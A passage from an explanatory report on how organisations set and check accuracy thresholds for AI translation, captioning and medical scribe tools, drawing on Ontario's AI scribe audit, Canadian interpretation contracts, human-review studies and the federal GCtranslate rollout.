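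Here *d* is the share of critical errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, *p* is the share of documents with a critical error (assuming no document has more than one), *H* is the average harm from such an error, and *r* is the cost of checking a document. The left side is the average harm that a check prevents.

If 2% of documents contain a critical error, each error does $5,000 of harm, and a reviewer catches 80% of them, then checking a document prevents an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $80 of harm. A check costs $40, half that amount, so the organisation should pay for it. Over 1,000 documents, it would spend $40,000 to prevent 16 critical errors and $80,000 of harm. Four errors would remain, doing $20,000 of harm, so the organisation must still decide whether to publish these translations at all.

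The rule also gives an acceptance threshold for raw machine translation. With these figures, the check is no longer worthwhile when *p* is below $40 / (0.8 × $5,000), or 1%. The threshold gets stricter as more people read a document, because the expected harm rises with the number of readers while the check costs the same. If the expected harm were ten times as great, the organisation should review everything unless fewer than one document in 1,000 had a critical error.

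The result depends heavily on *d*, which is easy to overestimate. If reviewers caught only 30% of critical errors, a $40 check would prevent only $30 of harm.

It also depends on whose losses go into *H*. The organisation pays for the check, but the patient who takes the medicine wrongly bears most of the harm. If the organisation expects to bear only a tenth of it, through complaints and compensation, it will put *H* at $500. The check then seems to save $8 but costs $40, so a manager who looks only at the organisation's budget will skip it. The calculation is correct for that budget, but patients lose an average of $72 for each skipped check.

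People who refuse to put a price on a death will not accept the rule where lives are at stake, and may want to require a check on every medicine leaflet, whatever the cost. The rule is still useful for much ordinary material, such as instructions for renewing a parking permit, where the worst outcome is a fine.

### How much testing a claim needs

To use the rule, an organisation needs to know *p*. Testing a few documents reveals almost nothing about rare errors, yet many organisations try only a few, find no serious mistakes and conclude that the system is safe.

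If the true rate of critical errors is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

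| Documents tested, all clean | Critical-error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Two clean documents therefore rule out only a system that gets more than 78% of documents critically wrong. To show that the critical error rate is below the 1% threshold from the example above, the organisation needs 299 clean documents, or 473 documents in total if one contains a critical error. Even a system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 documents without a critical error.

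At $40 a check, testing 299 documents costs about $12,000. An organisation that publishes 100 leaflets a year could check every leaflet for two years for $8,000, which is less than it would spend on testing whether it could stop checking. Large-scale testing makes more sense for a vendor or a national health service, which can spread the cost over many thousands of documents and share the results.

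The calculation assumes that the documents are a random sample of the ones the organisation will publish, in the same languages. It also assumes that the checkers find every critical error. If they find only 80%, finding none in 300 documents is compatible with a true rate of about 1.25%. 300 sentences from one leaflet provide weaker evidence than 300 leaflets, because errors in the same text often have the same cause.

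Uncertainty of this kind remains even after an apparently perfect result. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave AI models 136 groups of easy questions. The best models solved at least one question in every group, but the 95% confidence interval for their success rate still goes down to 97.3%. (They used a slightly more cautious formula than the one above.)

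### Better than whom?

Buyers often ask whether a system is as good as a person, and the answer can be yes or no, depending on which people it is compared with. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen found that English captions from the software Lexi averaged 98.56% accuracy, counting mistakes about who was speaking. That is slightly better than the 98.4% average for live captions on British television between 2013 and 2015, nearly all of which were made by human captioners, but worse than the 98.9% to 99.4% that human captioners averaged in later North American samples.

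The choice of tasks also affects the human score. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of their original questions without a calculator or other tools. People got 80.3% right. The researchers then dropped ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score to 90.8%. The best AI model got 97.8% on a single try at the final questions and their variants.

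The model's higher average does not mean it can safely replace a person. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. A supervisor who expects the model to make human mistakes may therefore look for errors in the wrong places. Human captioners also make different errors from captioning software. They tend to leave things out when speech is fast, and they can correct a misleading caption a moment later if they notice it.

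Sometimes there is no person to compare the AI with because nobody would otherwise have done the work. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen describe automatic captions as "access in bulk" because they are cheap enough for events that previously had none. A deaf employee at a staff meeting may well prefer captions that score 97% to none. This is a strong argument for a lower threshold, but it is weaker when people have another way to get the information. A Spanish-speaking patient with only an English leaflet might ask the pharmacist or call a relative who reads English. Once she has a fluent translation, she has no reason to ask anyone, so a hidden error could leave her worse off than having no translation.

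A fair comparison measures the system against what people would do without it. If a hospital would otherwise hire a professional interpreter, it should compare the system with a professional interpreter. It should compare the system with an average bilingual employee only if such an employee does the job now.

### Right once or right every time

An AI system can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, or fail when the question is reworded. A test that asks each question only once will not reveal this. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure it. They arranged the questions in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that make small changes to details such as names or layout. They put each question to a model six times and estimated how often the model would get all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in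 a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 percentage points apart on a single try, but more than 29 points apart when the models have to be right every time. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

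On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. An organisation can catch some of these inconsistent errors by running a system twice and comparing the answers, but the comparison misses errors when a model makes the same mistake every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were mostly of this kind.

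These percentages are not error rates for everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. More than half of the questions involve pictures, and misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also never tested people repeatedly, so the results don't show how well a tired person would do on 16 tries.

An organisation can still borrow the method. Before a tax authority puts a chatbot on its website, it could ask the chatbot about the filing deadline several times, varying the wording as taxpayers would, and require every answer to be right. It would still need to test just as many topics, because sixteen correct answers about the filing deadline, though good evidence that the chatbot gets that deadline right, are very little evidence of how it handles tax credits.

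## How buyers score and approve AI systems

Measuring accuracy protects people only if the result affects which system an organisation buys and keeps. In a formal purchase, the buyer writes down its requirements, vendors declare that their products meet them, and evaluators score the bids. Bids that reach a pass mark earn a contract or a place on an approved list, and the buyer is then supposed to monitor how the product performs. Any of these steps can omit accuracy, even if nobody decided that it doesn't matter.

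### Requirements

A buyer could follow IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI that the engineering association IEEE published in 2025. The IEEE Standards Association's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the standard's six stages: defining the problem, preparing the call for bids, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Evaluating the vendor and the product separately is sensible because a well-run company can still sell an AI note-taker that gets drug names wrong.

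The IEEE Standards Association's examples of what to ask for in a call for bids include data transparency, mature governance and the ability to adapt to new regulations, but not accuracy. The official scope of its standard describes definitions and a process for government buyers, with no minimum level of quality. A single standard for every kind of AI could hardly set a useful minimum, so buyers still have to choose their own thresholds.

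In July 2025, Executive Order 14319 required US federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to write this requirement into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's design and test results. An OMB memorandum from April 2025 also requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy score, so each agency decides what result is acceptable.

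A requirement without a number is easy to meet, since any vendor can agree that its system "produces accurate notes". A requirement that a vendor could fail would specify which errors count, which notes are checked and how many errors are allowed. For example, a buyer could require that the notes from 300 randomly chosen consultations contain no wrong drug or dose.

### Vendor declarations

Many public buyers rely on vendors to describe their own products. One form for this is the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, which began as a group of US state and local governments and now has more than 600 public-sector members. The form's 23 open-ended questions include how the vendor measures performance and what results the product currently gets.

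In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. They found no performance results in 21 of the FactSheets. In 18 of those 21, the vendor mentioned a performance measure but gave no number for it.

That leaves 18 FactSheets with some kind of result, but probably far fewer with one a buyer could use. Kuehnert and colleagues do not count the usable results, but they say only a small subset of vendors gave specific metrics or described how they tested. Some vendors gave an overall score without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Others reported business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time. None of the vendors had tested on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same data.

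Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got top marks for this. The interviews suggest that this is because vendors treat the forms partly as advertising, since the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry. Vendors also worry that competitors will read anything they tell a government. Many build on another company's model and do not know what data it was trained on. That is a fair excuse for saying little about training data, but they can still test their own products.

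Some buyers don't press vendors for details. One city finance specialist reported caring only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. The coalition reviews FactSheets mainly for completeness. The vendors in the study had volunteered to disclose something, so those who never fill in a FactSheet may well disclose less.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and combining them with independent audits, pilots or tests. But buyers cannot always test a system before buying it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports that cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. The vendor's description may then be the city's only evidence of accuracy when it decides whether to buy.

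Buyers do not always act on the weaknesses that vendors disclose. Ontario, Canada, bought a facial recognition service to check people's identities online. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the vendor had described its test group of 214 people as "too small" in its own 2022 report. The responsible ministry did not challenge the vendor, and at the time of the audit it had no plan for more representative testing. The ministry has since said it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse testers and the option of proving one's identity in person.

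### How Ontario scored AI note-takers

The same audit covers a purchase of AI scribes in which accuracy counted for very little. AI scribes are software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 scribe vendors for a list that doctors and other health professionals could buy from, starting in April 2025. These professionals can still buy scribes that are not on the list.

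Vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, including producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario accepted these declarations and moved the vendors to a second stage, where evaluators scored each bid out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
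| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, including pricing and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

The accuracy of a vendor's notes counted for less than 4% of the total score. A vendor could earn almost eight times as many points for its presence in Ontario, including local partnerships, ownership and headquarters location, and more than twice as many for signing the province's contract without changes. The points for clinical format depended partly on whether a vendor kept monitoring and improving accuracy, but this measured the vendor's practices rather than testing its notes.

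The pass mark was 371 points, or 70%, and no criterion had a minimum of its own. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, zero for bias and zero on every security question could still get

530 − 20 − 10 − 93 = 407

and pass with 36 points to spare. No real vendor would be perfect on everything else, but it would not have to be. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy. With zero for accuracy it would have scored 393, which is still a comfortable pass.

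A vendor with no presence in Ontario could get at most 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark, so it needed a perfect score on everything else.

The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future AI purchases, and setting a minimum score for each. The minimum matters more because without one, when the pass mark is 70% of the total, a bidder can score zero on any criterion worth up to 30% and still pass by doing well enough elsewhere. Without a minimum score, Supply Ontario would have had to give accuracy more than 159 of the 530 points to rule out every bidder that scored zero on it, whereas a minimum score would rule them out whatever the weight.

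Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave these subjects enough weight. But vendors attested to their own compliance with the mandatory requirements, so that stage added no independent evidence that the notes were accurate. The agency agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, which it said would ensure an emphasis on security and privacy, but it did not mention accuracy.

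A minimum accuracy score would also need a marking scheme that reflects the harm an error could do. If vendors had to get 14 of the 20 points, a vendor whose system recorded the wrong drug could still pass unless the scheme always deducted more than 6 points for that error.

### The two test consultations

The 20 points for accuracy depended on two simulated consultations. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings, and the vendors returned the notes that their systems had produced. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. They found at least one kind of error in the notes from each of the 20 systems that Supply Ontario went on to approve:

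- 9 systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 did so in both.

Many of these errors would be hidden from the next doctor to read the file. One invented finding was "no masses found", an ordinary phrase in a medical note. A doctor who reads it may assume a colleague has already checked the patient for lumps and see no need to repeat the exam.

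The counts can't be read as error rates for everyday use, because two consultations are far too few to estimate how often a system makes rare errors, as the previous section explains. Since every vendor worked from the same recordings, one unusual or badly pronounced drug name could also account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. Still, the evaluators noticed potentially dangerous errors, and the vendors passed anyway.

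The results may even overstate how well the systems perform. Vendors ran the recordings on their own premises, with no evaluator watching, and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General points out that a vendor could have altered the output or run a recording several times, which would have let it choose the best note. There is no evidence that any vendor did either, but a live demonstration would have made both much harder. The Auditor General recommended making live demonstrations compulsory. Supply Ontario said it agreed, but committed only to "consider" them.

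### Replies to the audit

Critics of the audit said its tests were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, says it is "not news" that scribes from 2024 invented things. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Henry Li, an Edmonton emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, says models are now much more accurate.

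They are very probably right that scribes have improved, but scribes still make errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician who finds his scribe generally highly accurate, told Glauser that it once recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq. It also recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. A colleague reading either note would have seen nothing wrong with it.

Even if the products have improved, a vendor could still pass with a zero for accuracy if the same criteria applied today. If the products have changed so much since 2024, the old results are also a poor guide to what doctors are using now, which is a good reason to repeat the test. None of Supply Ontario's responses to the audit includes a plan to do so.

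Falk and Li also argue that doctors are expected to review the notes. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares this to checking notes written by a medical student. A buyer can reasonably set a lower threshold for a draft that a doctor will check than for a finished document. But a buyer that relies on this review should make sure it happens, regardless of how many errors busy doctors catch. OntarioMD advised doctors to check their notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has promised to look into whether compulsory confirmation is feasible.

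Approval may also affect how carefully doctors check. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that physicians were assured that approved products met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor could easily take this to mean that the products had met a set standard for accuracy. Raza and Spithoff consider Supply Ontario's heavy reliance on vendors' self-reporting the most significant finding. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 had supplied no independent security report or certificate, only a declaration that they had the necessary documents.

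Falk's strongest point is his warning that, without a formal programme, physicians will turn to consumer tools that nobody has vetted. By his figures, 28% of Canadian physicians already use AI scribes. An unapproved transcription tool has already caused harm at an Ontario hospital. In September 2024, it recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. An approved list with a weak test may therefore be better than no list. But Supply Ontario could have had the list and also required a minimum accuracy score, which would have meant approving fewer products or approving them later.

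### Price as the criterion

Price counted for little in Ontario, where it shared 28 points with training and other business matters. But it was decisive when Canada's federal government hired human freelance interpreters to translate speech live in Parliament and at conferences. Buyers of AI must also decide whether to choose on price once every candidate has passed a quality test.

Under contracts from September 2023, the government's Translation Bureau had to match interpreters to each job by availability, languages, security clearance, location and a quality index. It then had to choose at random among those equally suitable. Between 1 February and 28 April 2025 it did not always do so. One interpreter, who normally worked for the bureau at least three days a week, reported only 15 offers of work between November 2024 and April 2025.

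Four interpreters complained to the Procurement Ombud, who reviews complaints about federal contracts. The Office of the Procurement Ombud's *Administration of Contracts for Interpretation Services (1/4)* (2025) concludes that the department in charge broke the contract and caused "a significant fairness issue". The department first blamed a misunderstanding, but in October 2025 it admitted that one or more employees had told others to disregard the relevant clause. The last of the four reports, *Administration of Contracts for Interpretation Services (4/4)* (2026), reports a strong suspicion of bad faith but not enough evidence to prove it. The Ombud recommended compensation for lost work.

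On 12 January, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2026) acknowledged that it had assigned interpreting work "based on price rather than on a random selection", but said this had not affected quality. In a second statement on 24 February, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2026) repeated the assurance about quality but left out the words "based on price". The Ombud had not assessed the quality of the interpreting, and the department gave him no records of how it had assigned the work, so outsiders have little way to check the assurance.

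The Translation Bureau (2025) announced that under its next arrangement, interpreting work would go first to the accredited interpreters with the best rates, provided they were available and had the right languages, security clearance and location. The tender notice, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Parliamentary and High Level Conference Interpretation Services in Official Languages*, lists the selection criterion as "Lowest Price". The bureau explained that freelancers' daily rates had risen by nearly 70% since 2019.

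Choosing among qualified interpreters on price can be reasonable. The bureau sets its own accreditation exam, a far more serious check than sending two recordings to vendors, and says it will keep evaluating interpreters' performance. If everyone who passes is good enough for Parliament, paying more for a better interpreter wastes public money.

But this relies entirely on the exam. The bureau reports that all its freelancers have the same quality index and takes this as proof that accreditation measures skill well. An index too crude to tell a good interpreter from an excellent one would give the same result. Freelancers have objected that accredited interpreters differ greatly in knowledge and experience.

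When buyers set a minimum score and then choose the cheapest system that meets it, vendors have little reason to improve their products beyond that minimum. For example, if a broadcaster requires captions to score at least 98%, a system that scores 98.1% will win over one that scores 99.4% if it costs a cent less, although its weighted error is about three times as high. A buyer who cares about the difference can give extra credit for accuracy above the minimum, or set the minimum higher.

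### Contract and monitoring

A buyer can enforce an accuracy requirement only if it is in the contract. In the US cities covered by *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, cities and vendors often started from standard agreements prepared by their lawyers, and the vendors' versions included their own terms of service. Such an agreement may cover technical support but not wrong answers. A more useful contract would state the acceptance threshold, let the buyer repeat the test, require the vendor to report serious errors and changes to the underlying model, and specify what happens if the product falls below the threshold.

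Model changes matter because an approved product can change without a new purchase. A vendor may replace the model inside a scribe several times during a contract. The new version will usually be better overall, but it may be worse at something the buyer cares about, such as recognizing a particular accent or drug names.

Supply Ontario's monitoring since the audit mostly covers security. The agency says all current scribe contracts now require a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls on things like security and confidentiality. The report doesn't test whether the scribe's notes are accurate, so a vendor could do very well on it while its scribe kept recording the wrong drugs. An equivalent check for accuracy would be a yearly test on new consultations, by evaluators who have the recordings.

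Even a clear contract clause has little effect if nobody checks that people follow it. The interpreters' contracts specified exactly how to assign work, but the Office of the Procurement Ombud found that the department's monitoring had been ineffective. The interpreters uncovered the problem themselves by asking colleagues for copies of their schedules. They had a strong reason to investigate because they had lost income. A patient whose file lists the wrong drug has an even stronger reason to investigate, but she may never see the note containing the error.

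### When the audience can hear the fault

Some errors become public without any monitoring. In late November 2025, Amazon's Prime Video added AI-generated English dubs, labelled "AI beta", to several Japanese anime titles, including *Banana Fish*. Viewers shared clips of characters speaking flatly in emotional scenes, voice actors objected, and Amazon removed the English dubs within days.

In effect, the audience set the threshold. Viewers could hear that the acting was bad without knowing Japanese, and they could complain in public and go back to the subtitles. Amazon risked losing subscribers and could easily undo its decision. Supply Ontario had no such audience, because patients don't usually see their notes.

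However, the complaints about the anime mainly concerned delivery, which is closer to fluency than to accuracy. Most English-speaking viewers would not have noticed if the AI had reversed the meaning of a line, as long as the voice reading it was lively. Audience pressure therefore gives Amazon a strong reason to improve the voices but a much weaker one to check the translation.

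## What human review catches after purchase

Defenders of Ontario's AI scribes said that doctors would check the notes. Buyers of translation tools often reason similarly that a mediocre system is acceptable because a person will correct its output. Whether this justifies a lower threshold depends on how many errors that person catches.

If a share *p* of documents contains a critical error, and reviewers catch and correct a share *d* of those errors, then the share of documents that still contains one after review is

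*p* × (1 − *d*)

In the earlier example, where *p* was 2% and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, 4 documents in every 1,000 still had an error. If reviewers catch only 30%, 14 do. The formula also gives the highest error rate a buyer can accept in the raw output. That rate is ten times what the buyer would tolerate in the final documents if reviewers catch 90% of errors, and twice if they catch half. If half the documents skip review altogether, *d* falls by half.

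### What lowers the share caught

Reviewers need the source to catch most omissions. Without it, Popović's readers missed nearly nine in ten. If an office asks a Spanish-speaking colleague to review a translated leaflet but doesn't give her the English, it mostly gets a check on fluency. A doctor who checks an AI scribe's note has only her memory of the consultation, which fades as she sees more patients. In Ontario, she could also skip the check, because the scribes were not required to make her confirm that she had done it.

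Reviewers also need time. Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union that represents Canada's federal translators, complains that clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words within a few days because an AI tool is available (Vachon, 2026, in *Fédéral*). If a reviewer can compare 1,000 words an hour with the source, 200,000 words take one person five working weeks, so a team with a three-day deadline will have to skim.

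When 1% of documents contain a critical error, a reviewer sees about 99 safe ones for each dangerous one, and after a month of clean documents she may well come to trust the system and read faster. A more accurate system could therefore lead to more errors after review. Suppose the share of documents with a critical error falls from 2% to 1%, but the share of those errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 50%. The share of documents with an error after review then rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. These figures are invented, but an organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in documents, sending them through the normal review and counting how many of the errors are corrected.

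### Reviewers who cannot read the translation

Often the person who has to approve a translation can read only the original, like the pharmacist with the Spanish leaflet. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, measured how well such people judge translations. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine wanting to pass on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each of the 72 participants whose answers counted saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first.

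Ten of the translations were safe, though five of these had small slips such as a spelling mistake. The other ten contained errors that the researchers had planted, nearly all of them critical. Five bilingual annotators had judged which were which. Participants first decided without help, then decided again with one of four aids, assigned at random:

- error highlights, where software marked suspicious words in the Spanish;
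- an AI explanation, where a language model described the quality of the translation in a few sentences;
- a back-translation into English;
- a question table, where a model asked questions about the English text and answered each one twice, from the original and from the back-translation.

For the pharmacy's leaflet, one question in the table might be when to take the medicine, with the answers "not on an empty stomach" and "on an empty stomach". The table showed matching answers in orange and different ones in blue, so the pharmacist would see which answers to check.

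| Aid | Bad translations caught | Good translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 27% |
| Error highlights | 55% | 25% |
| Back-translation | 62% | 20% |
| AI explanation | 68% | 29% |
| Question table | 69% | 15% |

Without help, people flagged about half of the bad translations but only about a quarter of the good ones, so they were not simply guessing. Spanish shares names, numerals and many words with English, which probably helped. Someone checking Chinese would have fewer such clues.

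The highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve decisions overall. They marked words in a language the participants couldn't read, and one participant called them useless because they did not show what the marked words meant. Participants using the AI explanation caught nearly as many bad translations as those using the question table, but they also abandoned correct decisions more often than with any other aid. Participants still found the explanation and the question table equally helpful, so a buyer should not choose a review tool by asking staff which one they like. Each group had only 18 people, and the difference between the question table and back-translation was not significant.

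If 20 of an office's 1,000 translations had a critical error, these results suggest that unaided staff would send about 10 of the 20 to a bilingual colleague, along with some 260 good translations. With the question table, they would send about 14 of the 20, along with 150 good ones, and still publish the other 6 with critical errors. Real staff may do worse, because an office worker on a deadline expects the translation to be fine. In the experiment, half of the translations were bad, and participants knew they were judging quality. Better aids could improve the results, since Llama 3, which wrote the explanations and questions, is now an old model.

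Earlier experiments on back-translation had mixed results. Ki and colleagues cite Zouhar and colleagues (2021), who found that it made people more confident in translations without making their decisions more accurate. They also cite Mehandru and colleagues (2023), who found that it helped physicians find critical errors more effectively than a quality-estimation score did. This makes sense because a score only indicates that something may be wrong, while a back-translation lets a physician see a wrong dose in a language she reads.

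### Professional post-editing

Review works much better when the reviewer is a professional who knows both languages and has both texts. In a comparison published in July 2026, 27 professional translators worked on government legal documents, from English into Spanish. They translated from scratch, post-edited machine output and evaluated quality with a version of MQM, while software logged their keystrokes. Post-editing took significantly less time than translating from scratch, and the overall quality was similar. GPT-4 scored higher overall than Google Translate and DeepL.

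This is good evidence that post-editing can replace human translation. It is weaker evidence about *d*, since two texts with similar overall scores can differ in their critical errors. It also doesn't cover lighter review, such as a bilingual secretary skimming the French.

Post-editing is slower than publishing the raw output because someone has to read both the source and the output. A day's delay matters little for a leaflet that patients will use for years, but it is too long for an email about this afternoon's meeting.

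### GCtranslate

Canada's federal government relies on human review to catch mistakes made by GCtranslate, its own AI tool that federal employees use to translate between English and French. The Translation Bureau developed it after finding out what staff were already using. Reevely and Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* that public servants had been putting potentially sensitive material into free online services. Zepporah Toh, an official who worked on the tool, explains in the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026) that employees had grown impatient with waiting days or weeks for a translation.

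The bureau trained GCtranslate on its own past translations, which total 8 billion words according to Slator's *Government of Canada Launches GCtranslate*. This should help with official terminology and Canadian French. The tool is also secure enough for some confidential documents and keeps its data in Canada.

Toh says her team had to deliver quickly and did not have time for all the government's usual project steps, some of which she considers unnecessary. She does not say the team skipped accuracy tests. Translators assess the quality of the output, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), and the bureau plans to retrain the model periodically.

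Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that includes the bureau, gave the tool to its own staff in June 2025 and to other departments that September. A government-wide rollout began on 30 April 2026 and is due to finish by March 2027. By 30 June 2026, 69 federal organisations could use the tool and it had translated about 380 million words, according to the Government of Canada's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Language professionals translated about 253 million words in the year to 31 March 2026. The periods differ, and much of what the tool translates is email that would never have gone to a translator. Still, professionals cannot review everything, because they would have to check more text than they now translate.

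### Which translations a professional must check

The government therefore has to decide which documents need a professional. The *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, from the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, makes GCtranslate the default AI tool for routine internal translation. Institutions must have a professional translator review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For all other translations, a review is "strongly recommended" to make sure that the English and French are of equal quality, but the notice doesn't specify who should do it.

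Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a presentation for staff, gives examples:

| Errors could have serious consequences | AI translation is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Informal emails between colleagues |
| Submissions to Cabinet | Invitations to internal meetings |
| Web pages and official social media posts | Teams messages |
| Health and safety advisories | Personal notes |
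| Calls for tender and contracts | Minutes of internal meetings |

This is a sensible way to set thresholds because it matches the amount of checking to the likely harm, and most mistakes in a meeting invitation are easy to fix. Employees must still carefully review the machine's output themselves, even for the documents in the right-hand column.

An internal email telling laboratory staff which chemicals not to store together may look routine, but if the translation drops the "not", someone could be injured. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* offers a better test than the document's audience. It recommends a professional translator if an error could, among other things, misinform people, endanger their health or safety, or violate their language rights. By that test, the email needs a translator. But the employee who wants to send the email,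 probably soon, has to apply the test.

That employee may also be the only person who checks the result. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a notice to the agency's staff, warns them that the tool may generate errors, and the policy notice does not require anyone else to review routine text. An employee who reads French well can check the translation herself. An English speaker with weak French, much like the participants in Ki's experiment, has the original but can't properly judge the translation. Unless she sends the text to the bureau, she is expected to catch errors she has little chance of finding.

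The policy notice requires each institution to confirm that it has adopted GCtranslate within 90 days of getting access, but not to report how many public documents a professional reviewed or how many errors the reviewers found. With those two figures, the Treasury Board, which oversees the policy, could see whether the compulsory review happens and estimate the tool's *p* for the documents that matter most. The Board has promised to monitor the tool and reassess the notice within two years.

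### How accurate is it?

The public figures for GCtranslate mostly describe how much people use and like it. During the pilot, more than 90% of users said they were satisfied. Users who can't read the translation well can judge the tool's speed and convenience but not its accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing on AI in the public service, states that the tool is already improving "translation speed and accuracy". The June 2026 announcement mentions better translation quality but gives no error rate.

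In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported that GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months. This is unsurprising for a tool that translated 380 million words, since even one major error in every 10,000 words would add up to 38,000. To judge the tool, an outsider would need to know how many errors it makes per thousand words, how many are critical, and how many reached readers after review.

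The department's example of an error is the word "bin", which the tool translated as *poubelle*, a rubbish bin. A French-speaking employee looking for parts would probably work out that it meant a parts bin, but she would be less likely to notice a wrong date.

### The dispute over translators' jobs

The compulsory review rule works only if there are enough translators to do the reviewing. The Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 jobs over five years by not replacing people who retire or resign, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The jobs include administrative and management posts as well as translators. In its business plan, the Bureau attributes the cuts to an overall drop in demand for traditional translation, as departments turn to free online tools or pay for their own AI.

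The government's case for GCtranslate is strongest for text that nobody would have sent to a translator. Toh says employees use it for everyday material that never went to the bureau. Without it, a French-speaking employee might get an English-only email, or one that a colleague had run through a free website at the risk of exposing confidential information. The government also argues that the tool frees translators for what a spokesperson, quoted in Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, called "complex, high-value government content". The department says it will adjust its plans for job cuts if demand rises and will keep enough in-house staff for high-quality translation.

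The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, the union for some 800 federal translators, interpreters and terminologists, argues that the cuts create a two-tier system. More than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so French speakers get most of the errors. The union also says that more and more AI translations go out without review. *« Le français en paye le prix »* (Rebei, 2026) reports that two other public-service unions and members of two opposition parties joined the union on Parliament Hill in October to oppose the cuts. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, has no stake in the jobs and partly agrees. She told The Canadian Press that AI can be useful for translation but a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

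The union has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point about French speakers is correct. The government could easily test the union's claim about missing reviews by counting the reviews.

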